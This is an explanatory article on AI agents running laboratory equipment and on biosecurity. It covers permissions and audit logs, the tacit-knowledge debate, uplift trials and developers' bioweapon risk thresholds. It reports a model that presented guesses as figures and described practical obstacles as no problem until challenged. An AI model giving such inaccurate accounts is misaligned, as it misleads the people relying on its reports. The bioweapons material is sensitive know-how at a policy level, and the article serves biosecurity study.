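The article favours approving a procedure and a set amount of materials in advance, and requiring a person's approval only for significant departures. Carnegie Mellon could, for instance, have allowed up to two extra plates and any top concentration between 50 and 200 micrograms per millilitre. The agent could then have repeated its test while nobody was awake, and the laboratory would have known who had permitted it. Deciding beforehand which departures are significant is difficult, because researchers can list only the ones they foresee, and unforeseen ones are the most likely to need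 judgement.

Physicists have started to build such systems. QLab, the National Quantum Laboratory in Maryland, worked with the Duke Quantum Center on a control system for experiments with trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. For each operation, the system formally defines what a person must authorise and what the agent may decide. QuEra also has written rules for agents that work on its control code. The company says it treats an agent like a strong engineer who has just joined the team, and that the main question is what must happen before the newcomer touches the code.

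Whatever a laboratory permits an agent to do, someone may later need to reconstruct what happened. A transcript of the agent's conversation is not enough, because it doesn't show what the instruments did. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends that laboratories keep the approved design, the steps the machines carried out, the identity of each sample, the calibration and software versions, and every change and approval. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes timestamped records that link each measurement to the command that produced it. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* replays a run for a reviewer, with each line of code next to the video and the state of every well.

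The article also raises a fair objection to these criticisms, which is that laboratories already make mistakes, lose records and depend on exhausted people, such as those who change plates at 4 a.m. in Zihao Song's account. An agent should be compared with the laboratory as it now runs, including its failure rate and delays. By that standard, an agent with clear permissions and good records could be an improvement. MHS is an interface, so it can reasonably leave each laboratory to decide who is in charge of an experiment, provided it gives the laboratory a way to enforce that decision. Nobody outside the preview can tell whether it does, because the details of its permissions and logs are not public.

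### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will soon settle some of these questions for some machines. On 20 January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. TNW reports that it will cover AI-based safety functions and machines with "self-evolving" behaviour for the first time. Safety functions protect people from injury, for example by slowing a robot arm when somebody comes close. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves and declare that they meet the rules. That will no longer be enough for certain high-risk categories, including machine-learning safety components whose behaviour evolves. A notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government, will have to assess these.

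TNW argues that an MHS file that limits an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function. Whoever writes the file may therefore have written a regulated safety component. This is plausible because safety components under the regulation can include software. But a fixed speed limit does not learn or evolve, even if the agent it restrains is an AI model, so the driver could fall under the regulation without needing the strictest assessment. A laboratory that relied on Claude to judge whether an arm could move safely near people would be closer to what the AI provisions address. Limits that only protect a sample, such as the cap on Ruetten's laser, may not be safety functions.

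The regulation only partly covers laboratories, because it exempts machinery specially designed and built for temporary research use in them. A rig that a research group assembles for one project could qualify. A robot arm or liquid handler sold to many customers probably would not, so the duties would fall mainly on equipment makers such as Universal Robots and Tecan. It is less clear who is responsible when a laboratory buys a certified arm and then writes its own limits for it. Anthropic's announcement does not mention the regulation.

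### Which concerns have a public answer

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Answered" means Anthropic or a partner has described a specific safeguard and published at least some evidence that it works.

| Concern | Public reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends a command that breaks a device's declared limits | The driver refuses it, whatever the model intended | Answered, on a small test |
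| The declared limits are wrong or incomplete | Expert oversight, and safety evaluations during the preview | Partly answered; no evaluations published |
| An agent ruins an experiment without breaking any limit | Experts correct the agent; outside researchers have proposed further checks | Partly answered |
| An agent changes an experiment without proper authority | Each laboratory decides what to delegate | Partly answered; no public account of how MHS enforces the decision |
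| An intruder or a corrupted driver controls the equipment | None on authentication, permissions, isolation, driver integrity or logs | No public answer |
| A driver counts as a safety component under EU law | None | No public answer |

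## Why is laboratory skill thought to limit biological misuse?

Biologists publish most of their methods, and AI models have made those methods easier to find and understand. Many biosecurity experts still think that few people could use the information to cause harm, because the laboratory work is hard. This claim is known as the wet-lab bottleneck.

The claim rests on the idea of tacit knowledge, which *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) traces to Friedrich Hayek and Michael Polanyi. Hayek, an economist, used the idea in 1945 to explain how buyers and sellers act on local understanding that they can't fully put into words. Polanyi argued in 1966 that scientists rely on traditions and learned practices as well as explicit methods.

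### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In October 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness and tests AI models for biological risk, published *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. The essay, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: weak, somatic and communal.

Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, in the newsletter Second Thoughts, mentions an incubator that runs hot when the weather warms the laboratory. The people who use it every day know this and a newcomer doesn't, but a note on the door would solve the problem. The tags in an MHS driver are meant for facts like this.

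Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. A written method may tell a biologist to "pipette gently", which means drawing up and releasing a liquid without damaging what is in it. How gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the pipette, and experienced biologists adjust their thumb pressure by feel. Olvera reports that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts.

Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team. Suppose one technician grows cells, a second photographs them and a third analyses the pictures. Over the years they have learned when to warn each other about a bad batch, and none of them could describe the whole arrangement. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has written most of the best-known work on this problem. She observes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that communal knowledge tends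 to disappear when a team splits up, because each member leaves with only their own part.

A single technique can require several kinds of know-how. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a test of sapphire quality in which physicists hang the crystal from a greased thread. During the Cold War, Soviet laboratories reported results so good that Western scientists suspected they were made up. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting Russian showed British colleagues that the trick was to grease the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The trick was easy to describe, but the amount of oil had to be right, and the British group practised for about a year before it matched the Soviet results. It kept trying partly because it had seen that the result was possible.

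Some judgments are harder to classify. Biologists say that healthy cells look "happy", and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that anyone can explain what that means or build a machine that recognises it. However, people can pass on a judgment without describing it. For example, a student or a computer program could learn from a thousand photographs that a biologist has sorted into happy and unhappy cells.

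### What past weapons programmes found difficult

The standard argument that laboratory skill limits biological misuse draws on history. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing biological weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieves what was expected, however much a programme spends. She and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet programmes. She estimates that the Soviet programme cost about $35 billion over sixty years and the American one about $700 million over 27 years, yet neither produced the weapons it was meant to produce.

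Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the obstacle to making biological weapons comes after people obtain materials and equipment, when they try to use them. Living organisms respond to small differences in handling and surroundings, and experience with one organism is of limited help with another. She thinks analysts underestimate this difficulty because they reason from nuclear weapons, where the first great obstacle is obtaining the nuclear material, so it makes sense to track materials and equipment. In biology, most materials and equipment have peaceful uses and are easier to obtain, so analysts infer that the weapons must be easy to make too.

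Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's clearest example is a weapon that one Soviet institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan was supposed to produce. The plant received samples and extensive written instructions, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, she reports, they needed three more years to adapt the process to the plant's equipment, conditions and expertise. The transfer took five years, and the product differed from the original.

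Good scientists also needed time to learn this work. One Soviet facility recruited leading virologists, who spent about five years acquiring the necessary skills while weapons scientists from another facility trained them. American veterans said they had worked for about two decades before they felt they knew their materials well enough.

Civilian laboratories have similar trouble. In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning to crush cells to get a usable extract. Schools teach the technique, and it is not secret. He mastered it in New York but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different. She concludes that such skills pass between people who work side by side for months, often without either noticing what one has taught the other.

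Experts may therefore underestimate how much they know. When she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe the whole process, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know. By the end he had decided it was not so simple. Her questions may have led him towards that answer, but former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

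Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience, compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching somebody and then practising under supervision. A beginner without a mentor often cannot tell why an experiment has failed. If a culture dies, they may take weeks to find the reason, or never find it.

### How much can be put into words?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argue that AI developers and evaluators should stop relying on laboratory skill as a barrier to misuse. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, so know-how stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They break a skilled person's knowledge down into separate capabilities and ask whether an AI model could give guidance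 on each one. They conclude that models can put much of this supposedly tacit knowledge into words, and that safety assessments which assume they cannot are falsely reassuring.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb without any scientific training. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, which summarises the paper's argument, Breivik relied heavily on online sources, chose between alternatives as circumstances required, and repeatedly solved problems his instructions did not cover. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory biology they are concerned with.

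The example shows that a determined person can learn difficult technical work without a teacher. It is weaker evidence that written instructions were enough, because Breivik learned a lot through trial and error. It is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. Chemistry can also be complex without being as unpredictable as work with living material, which can die or mutate between steps.

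Brent and McKelvey also asked three AI models from 2024 about a test task in virology and found their guidance accurate. This finding supports the claim that models can put such knowledge into words, and current models are considerably stronger. The finding does not show that a beginner could follow the guidance.

In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested that people may call some knowledge tacit because they can remember so many scattered pieces of information only by connecting them to years of practice. A model that has read all the pieces may not need the practice. His explanation fits weak tacit knowledge well, but it does not apply to physical skills such as pressing a pipette with the right force.

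Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts reach such conclusions by defining tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that better tools can record. She accepts that scientists can make some of it explicit when they work together, but says the rest resides in individuals' unconscious habits, in teams and in how an organisation works. She also argues that beginners cannot tell good instructions from bad ones, and that even with perfect instructions they would lack the manual skill to carry out the work and the expertise to adapt it to their own laboratory.

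Part of this dispute is about definitions. If tacit knowledge means whatever nobody can put into words, then a model's explanations can never contain any, however useful they are. The practical question is how much a person still lacks after receiving the best available explanation, and neither side's examples measure that. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that bad explanations can also hold people back. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a 2025 trial in which the AI advice was often wrong.

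An older paper, *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (Revill and Jefferson, 2014), took a position between the two. It concluded that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video, for example, can show a hand movement that a written method can only describe. But the paper also concluded that ignoring tacit knowledge still distorted people's view of the threat.

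### How hard are the basic skills?

SecureBio's essay instead criticizes people for treating easy and difficult skills as one barrier. Jia and colleagues arrange skills by how long they take to learn, from routine manual techniques, which take days or weeks, to diagnosing undocumented failures, which takes years. The essay accepts that the expert judgment needed for such diagnosis is an obstacle for novices. But it argues that basic skill is much easier to acquire than critics suggest, and that the simplest forms of misuse would require only basic skill.

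The number of people who have learned the basics supports the first claim. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. A reader who had worked with DNA made a similar point in a comment on Olvera's essay, calling its account of pipetting slightly exaggerated. In the reader's experience, ordinary coordination is enough for most liquids, and introductory chemistry courses teach students to notice when a bubble has spoiled a reading.

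This is good evidence that basic laboratory work does not take unusual talent. It is weaker evidence about people who learn alone, because most students have teachers, maintained equipment and classmates to ask. Jia and colleagues also mention amateurs who have succeeded at home, but successful amateurs are more likely to write about their experiments than those who fail.

The second claim, about how much skill misuse would require, matters more and is harder to check. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a weapon that can cause mass casualties, with many stages between the laboratory and its use, while Jia and colleagues consider the least demanding way to cause serious harm. Both could be right about their own case. Neither side can responsibly publish a full account of what misuse would involve, so outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust.

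### Skill, organisation or motive?

The historical failures had several causes. The American programme was poorly coordinated and had low priority. Iraq's government replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and in South Africa a dentist ran one of the facilities because he was loyal to the programme's head. Secrecy made matters worse because scientists often did not know that someone elsewhere in the programme could solve their problem.

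Skill and organisation are hard to separate in these cases. Managers who divide a team or dismiss its experts also destroy its tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in a discussion of her book by five scholars (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*) that a programme's success or failure comes from the combined effect of its internal organisation and its outside circumstances. She therefore does not argue in the book that a lack of manual skill alone stopped anyone.

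Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, asks how such a badly organised Soviet programme accomplished anything, and suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from political interference. She answers that the interference was constant, but that some directors worked around it. She adds that scientists do not necessarily do good work when left alone. South Africa's programme was free of political control, and its director used that freedom to enrich himself.

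Hymans also complains that the book doesn't say clearly what counts as success. In 1979 a Soviet facility accidentally released a dangerous agent, and he believes it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the town. But by the book's account, the Soviet Union did not yet have that weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a successful weapon must be able to cause mass casualties when delivered, and that this agent was still in development. Her definition suits a study of military programmes, but a programme that falls short of it can still be very dangerous, so such failures are less reassuring than they first appear.

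The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most relevant case, because it was not a state. Olvera says it had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists, including microbiologists, but failed for lack of hands-on experience. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in the interview that the people on its biological programme had essentially no expertise in biology, except perhaps for its head. Her book estimates that the cult spent about $10 million on the programme, a hundredth of the wealth Olvera mentions. If Olvera is right, money and general training could not make up for a lack of specific practice. On Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the case shows only that untrained people failed, which both sides would expect.

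Lack of motive may also explain why many groups never tried to make biological weapons, though it can't account for Aum Shinrikyo, which tried hard and later attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon instead. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, argues that terrorist organisations weigh time, resources and reliability, and have little reason to spend years on a weapon that may not work when explosives are cheap and predictable. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports the same reasoning from biosecurity practitioners, who add that biological weapons are hard to aim or time.

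The history is therefore an uncertain guide to what one person with an AI model could do. That person would not face interference from a ministry or have to coordinate a divided team. But they would also have no colleagues, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no individual can hold all the knowledge a weapon requires.

### From simple tasks to a long project

Someone who can do each step of a project separately may still fail to complete it. If a project has 20 steps and a beginner succeeds at each one 90% of the time, the chance of completing all 20 without a mistake is about 12% (0.9²⁰).

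If the beginner can repeat each failed step once, the chance of getting a step right rises to 99%, and the chance of completing the project rises to about 82%. But repeating a step helps only if the beginner notices that it failed. If they discover the failure five steps later, they have to work out which step went wrong and redo much of the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says a failure can waste weeks or months, and that scientists sometimes fail repeatedly and then succeed without knowing what changed.

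The arithmetic overstates a beginner's chances because it assumes that each attempt is independent. Someone who holds a pipette wrongly once will probably do so again. The ability to recognise and diagnose a failure may therefore matter more than skill at any single technique. It is largely part of the expert judgment that Jia and colleagues accept as a real barrier. Claude lacked this ability at Genentech, when it kept stirring a foaming sample.

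It is also the kind of help a good adviser could give. If AI models become able to reliably diagnose failures from a description or a photograph, a long project could become more manageable even for someone whose manual skill has not improved. Machines could also do some of the manual work, though Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that an automated laboratory still depends on human expertise even when its user has none.

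### Why the rarity of attacks proves little

Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. People often cite this record as evidence that biological weapons must be very difficult to make. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Adalja (2015) recalls lecturing on how easily somebody could make them. Listeners almost always asked why no large attack had happened, and he never had an answer that satisfied him.

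A lack of skill would explain why there have been so few biological attacks, but so would a lack of people who want to carry them out, a preference for other weapons, or fear of being caught. Transformer points out that attacks have remained extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. If many of these people have the necessary skill, something else must be stopping them. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it very hard to say whether knowledge is the barrier.

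Olvera asked two experts how many people in American academia have both the skill and the access to misuse biology. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 and the other 40 to 70. They disagreed about how difficult one technical step is and whether anyone would notice the work. A shortage of capable people could by itself explain much of the rarity of misuse if the lower estimate is right, but if the higher one is right, lack of motive and the risk of detection must explain most of it.

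The belief that biological weapons are hard to make may also have kept some people from trying. According to Egert's review in the roundtable, al-Qaeda's deputy leader said the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying they were easy to make. AI could therefore lead to more attempts by making people overconfident, even if it did not help them succeed.

We cannot tell from the record whether attacks are rare because few people are willing to carry them out or because few are able. In an imaginary country of 100 million people, an attack needs someone who is both. If one person in a million is willing and one in 10,000 is able, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of people who are both is 0.01. The expected number is the same if one in ten million is willing and one in 1,000 is able. In either case, there would probably never be an attack.

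If a new technology made everyone able to carry out an attack, the first country would have 100 potential attackers and the second would have 10. The rarity of past attacks is equally consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show how much protection would be lost if laboratory skill stopped being scarce.

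## What have tests of AI help in the laboratory found?

Experiments can answer some questions that the historical record leaves open. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. How much the AI model helps depends heavily on the task.

In a written test, people might have to explain why a culture died. In a planning exercise, they write a whole plan, which experts grade. At the bench, they do the work, and the sample shows whether they succeeded. Suppose a beginner has to choose between three reagents. In a written test, they can copy the question into an AI model and copy out its answer. In a planning exercise, they have to realise that the choice matters before they can ask about it. At the bench, they also have to notice that somebody left the bottle out of the fridge overnight.

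Many tests are benchmarks, which give an AI model tasks and score its answers. People take part only for comparison, if at all. Benchmarks measure what the model can do, not how much it helps a person.

### Relative and absolute uplift

In a hypothetical example, beginners attempt a hard task and an easier one. On the hard task, 1% succeed with the internet alone and 3% with AI. On the easier task, 50% succeed with the internet alone and 60% with AI. The relative uplift is larger on the hard task, because AI triples the success rate there and multiplies it by only 1.2 on the easier task. But the absolute uplift is larger on the easier task, at 10 percentage points compared with 2, or 100 extra successes per 1,000 people compared with 20.

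AI triples the success rate on the hard task, from about 1% to 3%, so 97% of people still fail with it. Readers need both success rates to judge how much the AI matters.

### Questions and plans

AI helps beginners a lot with biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised beginners' accuracy across several biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds (right answers per wrong answer). Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, or 12 percentage points, and beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. AI made little difference on one benchmark, a long-form virology exercise, where the group with AI scored 0.534 and the group without it scored 0.582.

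Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. A similar experiment by other researchers in 2023 had found no significant difference, and Anthropic attributes the change to better models.

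The planning trials show that 2025 models could improve a non-expert's plan. Nobody had to carry out the plans, and Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

### The Active Site trial

The first bench studies were very small. In 2024 Anthropic asked eight people to follow basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a small protein. By the paper's standard, AI gives real uplift only if it makes a beginner competent at the work, not just somewhat better than the internet group.

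Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. Active Site then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' filters for dangerous requests turned off. The best models at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the end.

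The five tasks were pipetting accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together they stood in for the laboratory work of making a virus. Participants were told what to achieve, but had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask staff or anyone outside for technical help, but could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

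The main measure, which Active Site registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

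AI did not significantly increase the number of people who completed the central tasks. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The result for people who attended regularly was statistically significant by the usual standard, but it was one of several comparisons. If AI made no difference, four independent comparisons would produce at least one P-value this low about 10% of the time.

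Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress by dividing the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps. On 21 of these steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI gave some benefit was about 86%. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered result.

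### What the result rules out

Only nine people in the trial completed the central tasks, which is too few to rule out a large effect from AI. The 95% range for the relative effect runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

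The trial provides much more evidence about absolute success. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a companion survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. On average, they forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. If the AI group's true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Under the trial's conditions, beginners using mid-2025 models almost always failed to complete the sequence.

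METR, which tests AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat (METR 2026). The result also gives future trials a baseline for what beginners can do without AI. Experts had disagreed widely about this before the trial.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But participants could work on the tasks only during sessions, and the trial ended after eight weeks, whereas a determined person could study in the evenings and continue for a year.

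The results also fit the view that learning basic skills is easier than finishing a long project. More than half the internet group successfully grew cells without a teacher, although the task requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells, which are standard examples of tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be harder than it was, and assembling DNA and producing the virus to be easier.

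### Why AI did not help more

One explanation is that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Another explanation is that beginners used the models badly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could interpret images. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

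The models also gave wrong advice, which beginners could not easily recognise. Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

Rodriguez and colleagues examined the advice more closely, using participants' chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 had completed the task, which suggested that most failures happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead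 of 21% (12 of 56).

This weakens the case that a lack of hands-on skill caused most of the failures, at least for this task. However, the 29 may have been more able or careful than the others, so people who chose wrongly might have done worse at the bench even with the right materials. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so difficult bench work seems to have mattered as well as bad advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions much better. They think a new trial could find more uplift.

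### How far have newer models moved on?

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and several generations have followed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this 2026 OpenAI model scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks than any model it had tested before. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help with questions a beginner can put into words. It remains better evidence about the manual work, which newer models don't change.

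Models have also become agents that can write code and check their own work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks in the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark that each combine biology with programming. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks without AI. Every model beat the median expert on every task.

One task was to write code that makes a liquid handler carry out a routine DNA procedure. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got perfect scores in all ten runs, while the nine experts averaged 0.20 out of 1. The experts' score measures their code, not how much of the procedure they could do by hand. They made programming errors as well as biological ones, had at most five hours, and received a flat $200 per finished task, which gave them little reason to perfect their code.

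The team then tried the task on a real robot with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025. A human assistant gave the model the manufacturer's instructions and photographs of the robot's deck, told it where the liquids were, and passed back error messages until the code ran. All three attempts succeeded, but that is too few to establish how reliable the method is. A method that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. Because the robot did the pipetting, the assistant needed much less manual skill than Active Site's participants did.

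Models do less well at adapting an experiment or interpreting unclear results. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real work, and asked nine models to suggest suitable changes. Claude Opus 5 got 59.2% of the available marks, and the others got between 34.1% and 47.1%. Scientists routinely make such changes because a published protocol rarely fits a new experiment exactly.

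*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests models on designing their own experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories, where most results come from real data. The best model averaged less than 50 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. This is a serious weakness for troubleshooting, because a model that attributes a culture's death to contamination without checking the temperature may repeat the experiment in the same faulty incubator.

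OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in November 2026. The tasks use raw data from routine experiments, because benchmarks built from published images may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Scientists publish their clearest images, so those benchmarks may not test whether AI can help a beginner interpret a blurred image from a failed experiment.

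These benchmarks suggest that current models are good at well-documented procedures and weaker at the judgment needed when something goes wrong. They cannot measure how much a beginner would gain, because even a model that is right 60% of the time may be much better than having nobody to ask.

### The missing trials

Only another bench trial could show how much the newer models help. METR proposes running one about every six months, because companies usually release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. Four leading models came out during the Active Site trial. That trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers finding people who can run one a bigger obstacle than the cost. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

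There also appears to be no public trial of how much AI helps experienced scientists in the laboratory. This may matter more for the most serious risks. The same model could be more useful to experts than to beginners, because experts can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, but they also have less to learn. METR says such trials would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is hard to define.

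In September 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). The report does not establish how much Claude helped them.

The closest evidence about experts comes from a planning exercise. For its September 2026 system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model, Anthropic paired each of five biologists with a specialist in using AI. The pairs had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a plant-disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure.

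Anthropic concludes that AI largely made up for the lack of specialist knowledge. But only five teams took part, and all of them used AI. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, an opinion that could have been tested with a comparison group.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI conclude

The September card covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers in a more restricted form as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

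Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but says it is hard to be fully confident either way. It concludes that the model has not reached CB-2. Experts who worked with the model on hypothetical scenarios rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Two of the three chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

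The model made mistakes that a beginner might not catch. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses, some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and its answers described practical obstacles as no problem until someone challenged it. According to Anthropic, people who knew how to question the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. This resembles the Active Site trial, though the model in this test was much stronger.

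Anthropic was less sure about CB-2 in June. In its card for the previous model, Mythos 5, it wrote that the model fell short of the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In November it released Fable 5.2, which has biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which is open only to organisations it has vetted (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

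OpenAI has two comparable levels, High and Critical. In August 2026, it treated its updated GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry. It also classed GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with extra training in biology, as High but below Critical, although it found the model better at beneficial biological work than the general model it was built from.

A test in the GPT-6.2 system card is closer to what MHS makes possible. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to design an experiment lasting several weeks, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The organisms were harmless, and the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift, so even a high score would be hard to interpret. In a separate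 exercise, two experts in pandemic science found the model weak at devising new biological threats.

### Do these tests measure real risk?

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and concluded that they were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Models had scored close to the maximum on most of the public benchmarks. Although a low score on such a benchmark is reassuring, because a model can't provide knowledge it lacks, a high score is ambiguous because the benchmark leaves out so much of the real work.

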